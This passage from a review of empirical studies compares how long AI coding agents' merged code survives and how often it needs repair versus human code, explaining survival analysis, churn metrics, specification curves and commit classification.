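Khemissi and colleagues conclude that humans mainly build on agents' work while agents mainly correct their own. This describes the typical reference from each group, but humans still made most of the corrections because they made far more references. If 41% of all human references were corrective, humans made about 790 corrective references, compared with 60 from agents. The 790 is rough because the human sample took 25 references for each of the five agents, regardless of how common each agent was, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much.

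One study found that agents make most of the repairs and the other found that humans do, so the question is still open. The two studies probably miss different repairs. Khemissi and colleagues can't detect a fix that never mentions the earlier PR, and agents may omit such mentions more often than developers do. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues can't detect human fixes outside their sample. The human and agent groups also overlap, because about half of the human references had help from AI (the paper gives both 43.4% and 56.6%).

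References also give a poor estimate of how many merges needed a fix. Even if each of the roughly 850 corrective references pointed to a different PR, they would cover only 2.5% of the agent PRs, and some of those PRs never merged.

### Failed acceptance or unfinished work?

Many of these corrections come quickly. In Khemissi and colleagues' data, 96% of Devin's references to other agent PRs and all of Codex's came within an hour of the original PR. A follow-up this soon may mean that the reviewer approved a faulty change, or only that the agent split a larger piece of work into several PRs.

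For example, an agent might correct how a program reads dates but leave out leap years. The reviewer may notice the gap, merge the PR because it is an improvement, and ask the agent to handle leap years next. Or the reviewer may believe the change is complete until a user reports a failure on 29 February. The follow-up PR could be identical in both cases, but the reviewer made a mistake only in the second.

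Takerngsaksiri and colleagues would count both as verified fixes, since their definition includes incomplete behaviour. Their first condition concerns only merge order, so the second PR could already have been open when the reviewer approved the first.

Human developers also often need more than one commit to finish a change. Wen, Nagy and colleagues (2021), in *Quick remedy commits and their impact on mining software repositories*, searched 1,497 Java projects for commits made within five minutes of the same developer's previous commit, with a message that mentioned that earlier commit. They read 500 of these and found that 458 did remedy the earlier commit.

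| What the quick remedy did | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added a missing change | 165 | 36% |
| Fixed a bug | 79 | 17% |
| Repaired the build | 68 | 15% |
| Reverted the previous commit | 58 | 13% |
| Corrected documentation | 49 | 11% |
| Cleaned up the code | 39 | 9% |

In one case, a developer listed three new sub-features in a commit message but had written only two, and added the third in the next commit. In another, a developer simplified a piece of code throughout a file but missed one place, and corrected it two minutes later.

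Only 17% of the quick remedies fixed a bug, or 32% counting build failures. The proportions for agent PRs could be quite different. Five minutes is usually too short for anyone to review the first commit, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' definition would exclude most of the clean-ups and documentation changes. But it would include many of the missing pieces, which were the largest group.

Merged bug fixes may need follow-up fixes much more often than merged PRs overall. Wen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Park and colleagues, which found that 22% to 33% of bugs took more than one attempt to fix. That is far above the 4.5% that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, but their figure is a share of merged PRs of every kind rather than a share of bugs.

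Researchers could read what people wrote at the time to partly separate unfinished work from faults that the reviewer missed. If the first PR's description mentions a planned second part, the reviewer probably knew that the work was incomplete. If someone opened a bug report between the two PRs, the reviewer more likely missed the fault. None of the rates above separate these cases, so they don't measure the share of merges that reviewers wrongly approved.

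### Why the rate is a floor

The 4.5% figure is almost certainly too low as a count of repairs, though. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues describe it as a lower bound because their conditions exclude slow fixes, fixes in other files and fixes inside PRs of another type.

Slow repairs may be the largest group of follow-up fixes. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 pairs of PRs in which the second fixed a defect that the first had introduced. The median gap was 88 days and the mean was 158, so a 30-day follow-up window would have missed more than half of these fixes.

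In one of their cases, a contributor to Pytest, a Python testing tool, changed how the tool recognizes virtual environments, the folders where Python projects keep their libraries. The new version looked for a standard marker file. The change passed review, but environments made with the popular tool conda don't contain that file, so Pytest began collecting test files from installed packages. The problem surfaced 23 days after the merge, and a second PR fixed it two days later, which would have been just within the 30-day window.

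Patel and colleagues confirmed each pair by running tests. The second PR's tests had to fail on the code as the first PR left it and pass after the repair. This is stronger evidence than a judge's reading, but few pairs could be confirmed this way. Of 11,609 candidate pairs, 2,262 remained after filtering and 815 after the researchers rebuilt the old versions and ran the tests.

The pairs can't show how often merges are faulty, because the researchers selected them for a benchmark. They kept only defects that a careful programmer could have foreseen, and left out simple reverts. The pairs also aren't limited to agent code, so the typical delay for agent PRs may be shorter than 88 days. Still, the finding that half of the fixes arrive in the first week covers only fixes that arrive within 30 days, so it doesn't show that most faults are found quickly.

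The 4.5% rate also omits fixes made only in other files, but this gap is smaller. If a developer renames a function but forgets to update a file that uses it, the fix goes in a file the first change never touched. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026) cites a study of the Linux kernel in which more than 13% of bug-introducing commits shared no file with the fix. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) found no shared file in 5.5% of cases in its Linux data and 13.2% in its Apache data. If agent PRs are similar, including these fixes would raise the rate to only about 5%.

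Nobody has measured how many repairs are in PRs of another type. AIDev automatically labels each PR with one main purpose, so a PR that adds a feature and also repairs an agent's mistake will usually be labelled as a feature. The study would also miss repairs that developers committed directly to the main branch without a PR.

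## Is machine-written code rewritten sooner than human code?

A search for follow-up fixes finds only the repairs that researchers can recognize and link to an earlier change. Other studies record when someone rewrites or deletes the merged code for any reason. These records include repairs that nobody labelled as fixes, but also many changes that weren't repairs.

### Churn across whole projects

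The best-known figures on code churn come from *Coding on Copilot*, a 2024 report by GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work. GitClear counts a line as churn if someone reverts or updates it less than two weeks after it was written. In 153 million changed lines, churn rose from 3.3% in 2020 to 5.5% in 2023. The report's 7.1% figure for 2024 is a projection that adds the increase from 2022 to 2023 to the 2023 figure.

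The projection seems to have been too high. LeadDev's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025), a set of slides based on GitClear's data, puts churn at 3.3% in 2022 and 5.1% in 2025. These figures don't directly continue the older series, because the 2024 report gave 4.0% for 2022. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) covers a newer GitClear study of 623 million code changes made between 2023 and 2026. The article gives no percentage for churn, but GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, says churn increased "only somewhat".

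Churn rose as AI tools spread, but the yearly figures don't separate AI-written lines from human-written ones. The slides take AI adoption from developer surveys, so they can show only that churn and adoption both rose. Other changes in those years could also have raised churn. For instance, a growing share of the data may have come from companies that rewrite a lot of new code.

Churn also depends on how often developers commit. If a developer commits a function on Monday and a better version on Tuesday, the Monday lines count as churn. If the developer makes the same edits but commits only on Tuesday, there is no churn. A tool that commits after every step could therefore raise the figure without causing more rewriting.

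By a rough calculation, AI-written lines would have to churn at more than three times the human rate to explain the whole rise. According to LeadDev, AI-assisted commits make up a quarter of all commits in GitClear's newest data. If AI also wrote a quarter of the lines in 2025, and human lines still churned at the 2022 rate of 3.3%, the AI lines would need a churn rate of 10.5% to bring the average to 5.1%.

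*AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) had better data on who was using AI, because it combined usage records from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code with 2,172 developer-weeks of commercial work in late 2025. Regular AI users churned 87 lines a week, compared with 9 for non-users. Regular users also produced about 4.2 times as much by GitClear's measures, so they churned a little over twice as many lines for the same output.

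But the two groups contain different people. Harding notes that heavy AI users are more often senior engineers or startup developers, and that developers tend to use AI most in intense weeks, when they may also rewrite more. When Harding compared regular users with their own work a year earlier, their output had grown by only 25%, so most of the 4.2-fold gap had other causes. The gap in churn could also shrink under that comparison. The data also don't show whether AI wrote the churned lines.

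### Churn before and after adoption

A more direct test compares the same project before and after it starts using AI. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, searched 14,785 repositories for developers' mentions of using ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot and found them in 156 projects. For 151 of these, they compared churn in the 360 days before the first mention with churn in the 360 days after it, using a two-week window as GitClear did.

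Churn, the share of lines that developers soon changed again, fell significantly in 87 projects and rose in 33. But a project's churn may fall as it matures, whether or not anyone uses AI. The researchers therefore also used regression discontinuity, fitting separate trends to each project's weekly churn before and after the first mention of AI and looking for a break between them. Of the 149 projects with enough data, 119 had no significant change, while churn rose in 15 and fell in 15.

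The line churn rates in this study are strangely high. Averaged over all commits, line churn fell from 68% to 50%, far above GitClear's 3 to 6%. It is also far above the study's own file churn, which fell from 17% to 6%, even though changing a line again always means changing its file again. Both sets of figures could be right if most of a commit's lines are in a few frequently changed files, but the gap is large enough that the direction of the change is probably more informative than the levels.

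The study also had little chance of detecting a problem with AI-written code. Of the 1,292 mentions, 1,000 came from one project and were for pull request descriptions that Copilot had written. The other projects averaged fewer than two mentions each. If AI wrote 2% of a project's lines and developers were twice as likely to rewrite those lines, churn would rise only from 10% to 10.2%. The sample dates from February 2024, before coding agents were in common use. Xiao and colleagues give good reason to doubt that churn jumps whenever a project adopts AI, but their study provides little evidence about how long agents' code lasts.

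*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied a more capable tool, the AI code editor Cursor. The study examined 807 GitHub repositories that adopted Cursor, according to Xia and Miller in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026). Bowley, in *AI Is still making code worse*, describes what appears to be an earlier version of the work as a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change in projects that adopt a tool with the change over the same period in similar projects that don't.

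Suppose churn rises from 4% to 7% in projects that adopt Cursor and from 4% to 6% in the others. The adopters' churn would probably have risen two points anyway, so the estimated effect of Cursor is the remaining one point. Subtracting the others' rise removes any influence that affects both groups equally, such as an industry-wide change in how people commit. The estimate is wrong if, even without Cursor, churn would have changed differently in the two groups. For instance, a team might adopt Cursor just as it starts a new product, when it would have rewritten a lot of code with any editor.

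The projects that adopted Cursor produced code faster for a while. They also had lasting increases in code complexity and in warnings from static analysis, which checks code without running it. Complex code may well need more rewriting later, but neither complexity nor warnings measure how soon code is rewritten.

### How to measure the life of a line

Project averages mix human and machine code, so several researchers have followed individual lines. They mostly use survival analysis, a set of methods for measuring the time until an event. Here, a line survives until someone modifies or deletes it.

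The main difficulty is that many lines are still unmodified when tracking stops. These lines are censored, meaning researchers know they lasted until then but not how much longer they will last. In this example of five lines, time is measured in days from each line's merge, so lines that merged later have less time on record.

| Line | Written by | Last day on record | What happened that day |
|---|---|---|---|
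| A | Agent | 10 | Someone modified it |
| B | Human | 20 | Tracking ended |
| C | Human | 30 | Someone modified it |
| D | Agent | 60 | Someone modified it |
| E | Human | 90 | Tracking ended |

A survival curve shows the estimated share of lines that are still unmodified after each number of days. The usual estimate, named after Kaplan and Meier, is

$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

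where $d_i$ is the number of lines that someone modified on day $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number of unmodified lines under observation just before. On day 10, someone modifies one of the five lines, so the curve drops to 80%. Line B leaves on day 20 without any drop, because nobody modified it. On day 30, someone modifies one of the three remaining lines, so the curve drops to two thirds of 80%, or 53%. On day 60 it halves to 27%.

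Line B still counts for the 20 days it was observed. Leaving it out would put survival at 50% after day 30, and treating it as if it had lasted would put survival at 60%. Such errors matter in real comparisons because agents' code is usually newer than human code, so more of it is censored early.

The hazard is the rate at which people modify lines that have survived so far. In the example, the two agent lines were observed for a total of 70 days, and people modified both. The three human lines were observed for a total of 140 days, and people modified one. That is one modification per 35 days for agent lines and one per 140 days for human lines, so the hazard ratio (HR) is 4. With only five lines, a ratio this large could easily be due to chance.

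This calculation treats the hazard as constant. Most of the studies use a Cox model, which lets the hazard change over time and assumes only that the ratio between the groups' hazards stays the same. Researchers can also restrict the model to comparing agent lines with human lines in the same repository, as the Mantel-Haenszel method does for follow-up fixes.

### Do agents' lines last as long?

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* that human code lasts slightly longer than agent code. They collected 111,969 PRs from June to August 2025, written by humans and by five agents: Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules. From the merged PRs, they sampled 1,560 commits for each agent and for humans, and checked the added lines three days, one week and three weeks later. These checks measure the same thing as a survival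 curve, but more simply and over a short period.

Nearly half of the human commits still had all their added lines after three days. The share was lower for every agent, both then and at each later check, but the differences were small. In a randomly chosen pair of one human commit and one agent commit, the human commit is 5 to 14 percentage points more likely than the agent commit to have kept the larger share of its lines (a Cliff's delta of −0.05 to −0.14).

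Part of the gap may come from the size of the changes. The median PR changed 376 lines for Claude Code and about 60 for humans, and a larger change has more lines that could later be modified. If each line independently had a 0.5% chance of modification, a 60-line change would survive intact 74% of the time and a 376-line change 15% of the time. Real edits usually affect many lines at once, so this calculation overstates the effect of size. Size can't explain the result for Codex, whose PRs were about as large as human ones.

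The results may also depend on where the measurement starts. Popescu and colleagues usually followed the first commit in a PR, to be confident that the agent had written it. But they counted the days from that commit, so code corrected during review also counts as lost. This would make an agent such as Copilot, which revises its work in public, look worse when a reviewer catches its mistakes. The study also compares commits from different projects. The researchers balanced the sample by popularity, but projects with the same number of stars can change at very different speeds.

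Rahman and colleagues avoided both problems by starting at the merge and comparing lines within the same repository. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged AIDev PRs in 215 repositories until the end of 2025. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), so people modified agent lines at a 17% lower rate than human lines. By the end, they had modified 28.0% of the agent lines and 34.5% of the human lines.

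That result gives every PR the same weight, however many lines it added. Devin's largest PR contains 41.6% of all Devin's lines and would dominate its results if every line counted equally. With lines weighted equally, the hazard ratio is 0.91 and the interval runs from 0.69 to 1.20, so there may be no difference. The evidence that agent code lasts longer is therefore much weaker than the evidence that people don't rewrite it sooner.

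The gap also appears only after the first two weeks. In the first 14 days, the hazard ratio was 1.01, so people modified agent and human lines at about the same rate. The ratio then fell to 0.85 up to day 90 and to 0.65 after that. Within 14 days, people had modified 12.0% of Devin's lines, 9.6% of human lines and 8.3% of lines from the other four agents. GitClear uses the same two-week window, and even Devin's rate is far below three times the human rate. Unless commercial projects are very different, AI-written lines probably didn't cause most of the rise in GitClear's figures.

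The gap after day 90 is harder to interpret. The median merge date was 9 April 2025 for human PRs and 18 June for PRs from the agents other than Devin. Day 100 therefore often fell in summer for human code and in autumn for agent code, and a project may have been busier in one season than in the other. When the researchers compared only PRs from the same repository and month, the hazard ratio for these four agents was 0.96 (0.74 to 1.24). That estimate is imprecise because only 128 of the 657 combinations of repository and month contained both agent and human PRs.

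Agents also worked on somewhat different files than humans did. Test files held 35.6% of the lines from agents other than Devin and 24.1% of human lines, and people modify test code later than other code. Adjusting for this and for each file's recent history moved the overall hazard ratio from 0.83 to 0.88, so perhaps a quarter of the difference in hazard comes from which files the agents worked on.

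The average also hides differences between the agents.

| Agent | Merged PRs | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 491 | 0.69 (0.57 to 0.84) |
| GitHub Copilot | 489 | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.94) |
| Devin | 412 | 0.96 (0.82 to 1.11) |
| Claude Code | 31 | 1.66 (0.81 to 3.41) |
| Cursor | 44 | 1.81 (0.91 to 3.60) |

The low ratio comes from Codex and Copilot. The ratios for Claude Code and Cursor are above 1, but they are based on so few PRs that the true values could be above or below 1.

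Rahman and colleagues also report one of the few survival figures for bug fixes alone. Among PRs labeled as fixes in AIDev, lines from the four agents other than Devin had a hazard ratio of 0.75 (0.57 to 0.98) compared with human fixes in the same repositories. Developers were therefore not rewriting these agents' fixes unusually soon. The fixes could still have been wrong, since a line that fails to solve a problem can stay until someone notices.

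Studies agree less on who does the rewriting. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Sawada and colleagues, who found that developers most often modify AI-generated files to extend features, and that humans do most of this work. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the modifications to agent lines, even though humans made far more commits. Both findings can be true because the first study covers whole files and the second covers single lines. A developer can add a feature to an agent's file without changing any line the agent wrote.

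### Why the reason for a change matters

Suppose one agent fixes a crash with ten correct lines, and a week later a formatting tool rewrites them all because the project has adopted a new code style. Another agent's ten-line fix contains one wrong line, which a developer corrects. Total churn is 100% for the first fix and 10% for the second, but only the second was faulty.

Code may be rewritten for reasons other than a fault. In the 2026 report, Harding lists many, such as indecision about what the product should do. The 2024 GitClear report, as Xiao and colleagues quote it, treated churned lines as incomplete or wrong when their author committed them. Data from Rahman and colleagues support Harding's more cautious view. They sorted the commits that modified agent code by the words in their messages, and only 35.6% were corrective, meaning that they repaired a fault, compared with 32.5%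 for human code.

Total churn can therefore look normal even if agents' code needs more repair, as long as people make fewer other changes to it. Xia and Miller found this pattern in a study of 182 open-source projects with regular agent activity, where they followed the lines that commits added between May 2025 and May 2026. Their data covers newer agents than AIDev does, but they report combined figures for all agents. They identified agent commits by author names and signatures, so some of the code may have reached the project without a PR.

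For every modified line, they found the later commit that changed it and classified that commit's purpose. Their program classified commits by the types of files changed and the words in the message, and passed unclear cases to a language model. One researcher labelled 100 commits by hand, and these labels agreed closely with the program's (kappa = 0.94). The hazard ratios below compare agent lines with human lines in the same repository.

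| Kind of later change | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Any change | 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45) |
| Any corrective change | 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12) |
| Bug fix | 1.51 (1.06 to 2.16) |
| Security fix | 1.20 (0.82 to 1.75) |
| Revert | 1.42 (0.57 to 3.54) |

Overall, there was no clear difference in how soon people modified agent and human lines. Corrective commits changed agent lines at a 49% higher rate than human lines, but commits for reformatting, releases or build settings were much less likely to change agent lines, which offset the difference. The result for reverts is inconclusive because the interval runs from 43% fewer reverts of agent lines to more than three times as many.

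Agent lines show no survival advantage over human lines once the hazard ratio accounts for censoring. By the end of the study, 75.8% of agent lines had survived, compared with 65.6% of human lines, but the agent lines tended to be newer, so people had had less time to modify them.

The comparison also has to account for lines that developers rewrite for other reasons. If someone replaces a faulty line on day 20 to add a feature, no bug fix can change that line on day 40. The Cox model removes the line from the comparison at day 20. Xia and Miller also fitted a Fine-Gray model, which keeps it in as a line that was never corrected. That model gave a ratio of 1.46 (1.02 to 2.08) for corrective changes, so the choice of model makes little difference.

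Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Most of this 1.3-point gap opened in the first few weeks after merge, and the gap then stayed about the same, which suggests that developers found many of the additional faults in agent code quickly.

But 4.0% could be higher or lower than the share of agent lines that were wrong. Bug fixes often change sound lines around the faulty one, which inflates the figure. The figure also misses faults that nobody has found and those that can be fixed by adding a missing check without changing any existing line. Corrective churn is still a better sign of defects than total churn, because it leaves out new features, reformatting and routine upkeep.

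Some of the 49% may come from how agents describe their work. In Khosravani and Mockus's data, bug-fix keywords were more common in Claude Code's commit messages (55.4%) than in human ones (41.8%). If agents use these words more freely, code that they modify will seem to need more correction. Suppose agents make half of the changes to agent-written lines and humans make all the changes to human-written lines. At those keyword rates, 48.6% of changes to agent-written lines would look corrective, compared with 41.8% for human-written lines. The ratio would be about 1.16 even with no difference in quality, so wording could explain part of the 49% but probably not all of it. Agents may also fix more bugs, in which case the extra corrections are real.

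Rahman and colleagues found much less sign of extra repair. Their overall hazard ratio of 0.83, combined with corrective shares of 35.6% for agent code and 32.5% for human code, implies that agent code receives corrective changes at about 0.91 times the human rate. This estimate is rough because the shares are based on commits and the hazard ratio on lines. The researchers also did not check their keyword rules against hand labels. They suggest that studies may disagree because they differ in unit, period and method of classifying commits, but they did not test this.

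Results also varied widely between the projects in Xia and Miller's study. In some, people modified agent lines much sooner than human lines, and in others much later, so the average of 1.49 is a poor guide to any single project. Xia and Miller linked this variation to project traits including how often PRs merged without review.

### Does corrective work build up?

Xia and Miller also asked whether projects spend more time on repairs as agents write more of their code. For each project and month, they compared the share of existing code that agents had written with the share of the next month's commits that were corrective. When the agents' share was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit was corrective were about 8% higher (odds ratio 1.08, interval 1.05 to 1.12). In a project where 30% of commits are corrective, that would raise that figure to about 31.6%.

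Agents' own repair commits don't explain this. When the researchers counted only human commits, the odds ratio was 1.09 (1.05 to 1.13). They conclude that developers do part of the extra work.

But the corrective share of developers' commits also rises when they hand other work to agents. If a team makes 30 corrective commits and 70 others a month, and agents take over 20 of the others, the developers' corrective share rises from 30% to 37.5%. The share of code written by agents rises too, so the two shares rise together even if the agents' code is flawless.

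The same pattern could arise from changes over time. The share of code written by agents tends to grow from month to month, and the share of corrective commits may grow too, for instance when a project has just released a new version and users are reporting bugs. The model adjusts for each project's usual level of corrective work and for the number of commits, but the researchers describe no adjustment for the calendar month. The line-level rates are better evidence on whether agents' code needs more repair, because they don't depend on how much other work developers did that month.

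## Why do studies of code survival disagree?

Studies comparing how long agents' and humans' code lasts have reached three different answers. Popescu and colleagues found that human lines last slightly longer, Rahman and colleagues found that agent lines do, and Xia and Miller found no clear difference. The studies used different projects and methods, so their results might reflect real differences in how long the code lasted or only differences in how they measured it.

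To investigate why studies disagree, Rahman and colleagues reused the 2,802 merged PRs from their earlier study. They ran 88 analyses of the same code, varying only the method. The PRs were of every kind, including both features and fixes.

### One dataset, 88 analyses

Researchers who track merged lines of code must decide how to recognize a line later, which files to exclude and how much weight to give each pull request. Most of these decisions have more than one defensible answer. A specification is one complete set of answers, and a specification curve shows the results of all specifications, sorted from lowest to highest. If nearly all the results show an effect in the same direction, the finding doesn't depend much on the method. If the direction varies, a researcher who ran only one specification could have reported either result.

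Rahman and colleagues combined five ways of selecting and tracking lines, three ways of counting them, two definitions of a modification and two kinds of comparison. They could build 44 of the 60 possible combinations. They used each one to compare human code with Devin's code, and again with code from the other four agents together (mostly Copilot and Codex).

The curve gives every specification equal weight, including some that use methods the study found to be faulty. It is better for showing which analytical choices affect the result than for settling the question by counting how many specifications support each answer.

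### Is it still the same line?

Suppose an agent adds `timeout = 30` as line 40 of a file, and a developer later adds an import at the top. The agent's line moves to line 41 unchanged. A program that tracks line numbers finds different code at line 40 and records a modification, while one that follows the line to its new position records none.

The first author checked both methods by reading the later history of 299 lines without seeing either method's results. When line-number tracking marked a line as modified, it was right only 35.9% of the time, compared with 98.7% for identity tracking. Identity tracking found 92.8% of the modified lines and missed the rest mainly because it can confuse a line with an identical one elsewhere in the file. The check covered only files with few later commits, so both methods may do worse on files with more.

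In one large sample, tracking lines by number instead of by identity raised the share of human lines recorded as modified from 29.0% to 64.5%, and the share of Devin's lines from 34.9% to 63.8%. Because the error was larger for human code, Devin's hazard ratio fell from 1.29 to 0.99. The earlier study by Rahman and colleagues largely avoided this problem because its tracker agreed with identity tracking on 96.8% of lines.

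The error from counting moved or rewritten lines as deleted can grow over longer periods. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) followed 32.5 million lines in 120 TypeScript projects and found that developers deleted half of them within 3.0 years. When every move or rewrite was counted as a deletion, the time appeared to be 1.3 years. Whether a rewrite should count depends on the question. Studies of wrong fixes should count rewrites, because developers often repair a faulty line by rewriting it, but renaming a file doesn't indicate that its code was wrong.

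Cosmetic edits are harder to classify. Rahman and colleagues found that 18.8% of the edits they recorded to lines' content changed only whitespace. One commit in the lingo.dev project restyled 128 lines written by Devin to pass an automatic style check. The researchers therefore tried a second definition of modification, which counts only edits to the code's structure, such as a new condition, and ignores changes to names, values and formatting. By that definition, the commit modified 17 lines.

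Counting only structural edits changed the size of the differences more than their direction. Compared with human lines in the same repository, the other four agents' lines had a hazard ratio of 0.81 when every edit counted and 0.72 when only structural edits did. Only the second was clearly below 1. But counting only structural edits would be a poor way to find wrong fixes. In the paper's example, changing a discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8 isn't a structural edit, although it changes the price and could easily be a bug fix.

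Files that nobody edits by hand caused a much larger distortion. Some are copies of outside libraries, and others are generated by tools, such as a script bundle that a build program recreates each time it runs. These files held 205,180 of the 854,139 lines, and 96% of those lines came from human PRs, most of them from a single bundled file. With these files included, 46.5% of human lines changed during the study, compared with 25.0% without them. Across all repositories, removing them raised both agent groups' hazard ratios from just under 0.4 to about 0.9. Keeping them could make agents' code appear to last far longer than human code, mostly because projects had rebuilt their bundles.

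### How much should each PR count?

Devin's largest PR, in a project called pdfme, added 36,537 lines, which is 41.7% of all Devin's lines. People modified only 4.8% of the lines in that PR. Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90 when every line counts equally, 1.19 when every PR counts equally, and 1.56 when every block of consecutive added lines counts equally.

Suppose an agent has one PR of 10,000 lines and nine PRs of 100 lines each. People modify 5% of the lines in the large PR and half the lines in each small one. The modification rate is 8.7% across all lines and 45.5% when averaged over PRs. Both figures are correct, but the first mostly describes the large PR and the second the small ones.

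Reviewers approve whole PRs, so counting each PR equally best matches the question of how often they approve wrong changes. On that measure, Devin's code does not clearly differ from human code (the interval for the hazard ratio is 0.91 to 1.55). Unlike Devin, the other four agents have no single PR that dominates their results, and their hazard ratio is below 1 by all three methods (0.89 per line, 0.72 per PR and 0.83 per block).

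The pdfme PR also helps explain why Devin's HR per line rose from 0.90 to 1.70 when Rahman and colleagues kept only PRs with at least eight months of later history. The extra months of follow-up made almost no difference; the HR rose because the rule excluded 142 of Devin's 412 PRs, including the one in pdfme, which had merged too recently. When the researchers excluded the same PRs but followed the others for only five months, the HR was 1.72, so the increase doesn't show that problems in Devin's code take months to appear.

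### Lines from the same project

Devin's code appears in only 31 of the 215 repositories, and those have more contributors than the rest (a median of nine, compared with four). Comparing Devin's code with human code from all 215 repositories therefore partly compares different projects. Devin's hazard ratio per line is 0.90 across all repositories. It falls to 0.62 when the pooled comparison includes only the 31 repositories with Devin's code, and rises to 1.06 when each line is compared only with lines from its own repository.

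Individual projects differ even more. In the weave project, people modified 17.2% of the lines written by agents other than Devin and 93.2% of the lines written by humans. In mini-qr, they modified 73.3% of these agents' lines and 1.3% of human lines, though the agents had added only 30 lines there.

Kraishan's churn results have this problem too, and Kraishan also defined churn differently from GitClear. For each PR, Kraishan took the file that the PR had changed most, counted the commits to that file in the 90 days after merge, and expressed the count per 100 lines in the PR. Claude Code had the lowest churn, with a median of 0.5 compared with 5.3 for humans. Copilot and Cursor were also below the human level, while Codex and Devin were close to it.

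But Claude Code's PRs were much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for humans. If the main file of each median PR received three later commits, churn would be 0.6 for Claude Code and 5.8 for humans, close to the medians Kraishan found. PR size alone could therefore produce nearly the whole gap. When Kraishan did not divide by PR size, the difference between Claude Code and humans was negligible. When Rahman and colleagues applied the design to their own data and accounted for the repository, no agent's churn differed clearly from humans'.

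Projects also affect how certain a result is. If a team drops a feature and deletes 5,000 lines that Devin wrote, an analysis that treats lines as independent counts that one decision as 5,000 separate pieces of evidence that Devin's code doesn't last. Clustered standard errors correct for this by allowing the outcomes of lines in the same repository to be correlated. The uncertainty then depends mostly on the number of repositories and much less on the number of lines.

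The correction increases the standard error for Devin's hazard ratio of 0.90 nearly fiftyfold, widening the 95% confidence interval from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent observations, the 466,000 Devin and human lines in this comparison provide about as much information as 200 independent lines would.

The table gives the number of each group's 44 specifications that showed a clear difference from human code, before and after clustering by repository.

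| Agents | Treatment of lines | Modified later | No clear difference | Modified sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | Independent | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Devin | Clustered | 1 | 40 | 3 |
| Other four | Independent | 42 | 0 | 2 |
| Other four | Clustered | 24 | 19 | 1 |

Most of Devin's "modified sooner" results came from the 22 specifications that compare code across repositories. When the analysis treated lines as independent, 15 of these showed that people modified Devin's code sooner, but only 3 did after clustering.

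Even three such results could easily be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues shuffled the agent and human labels among the PRs 500 times to remove any real difference, and repeated the analyses after each shuffle. About a third of the shuffles produced at least three "modified sooner" results (p = 0.35). But for the other four agents, fewer than 1% of shuffles produced as many "modified later" results as the real data (p = 0.008).

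Gurov ran into the same problem when studying which features of a line predict its removal. Nine of the fifteen features looked significant only when the analysis treated lines as independent. Gurov also read 22 published studies of how long code lasts and found none that clustered its standard errors. Xia and Miller clustered theirs by repository, so their intervals allow for dependence within a repository.

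### Which changes were repairs?

Knowing which later changes were corrective is more useful for finding wrong fixes than knowing how long lines of code last. Researchers usually try to identify corrective changes from commit messages.

Keyword rules are the traditional way to classify commits by purpose. Rahman and colleagues tested a version that first looks for a standard prefix, such as "fix:" for a repair or "feat:" for a feature. If there is none, it searches the commit message for 86 patterns and gives priority to signs of a defect. The lingo.dev commit that restyled Devin's lines begins with "fix: update PHP SDK code style", so it is classified as corrective, though it mostly changed the code's appearance.

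The researchers also gave 5,303 commits to three language models: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. Each model received the commit's message, file list and code changes, and had to name its main purpose. The researchers compared the rules and the models with the first author's labels for 618 of the commits.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that two raters would reach by chance:

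$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of commits that both raters labelled the same way, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Two raters independently labelled 100 of the commits and agreed on 76. Their kappa was 0.68, which implies that they would have agreed on about 25 by chance.

The keyword rules agreed with the first author's 618 labels with a kappa of 0.38. The models scored 0.69 to 0.72, individually or combined, which is about as well as another person did. They did just as well with only the commit message, so their advantage came from interpreting the message better rather than from seeing the code.

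Labels were more reliable when all three models agreed. They chose the same label for 521 of the 618 commits, and the first author agreed with 86% of those labels. When the models split two to one, the first author agreed with the majority only 54% of the time.

The keyword rules mostly erred by labelling too many commits as corrective. They gave that label to 584 commits that all three models classified as features or improvements, while only 57 commits showed the opposite pattern.

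Some keyword errors also affect results for agent code more than for human code. In their earlier study, Rahman and colleagues found that a search for "auth", meant to find security work, also matches the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to commits. This error made 29.7% of the commits that changed agent code look preventive, compared with 18.8% for human code. Matching only whole words reduced the shares to 3.9% and 3.5%.

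Agents also seem to use bug-fixing words more freely than people do. Among commits that changed agent-written lines, the keyword rules labelled 46.9% of agents' commits and 33.4% of humans' commits as corrective. The models' labels showed the reverse for Devin's lines, where 14 to 16% of agents' changes were labelled corrective, compared with 23 to 26% of humans' changes, and no clear difference for the other four agents' lines. Studies that rely on keywords will therefore tend to overstate how often agents repair agent code.

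### Does agent code need more repair?

Because even the models make mistakes, Rahman and colleagues used the hand labels to correct the shares. The idea is simplest with two categories. Let $s$ be the share of real repairs that a model recognizes, $f$ the share of other commits that it wrongly calls repairs, and $q$ the share of all commits that it labels as repairs. The true share is then

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

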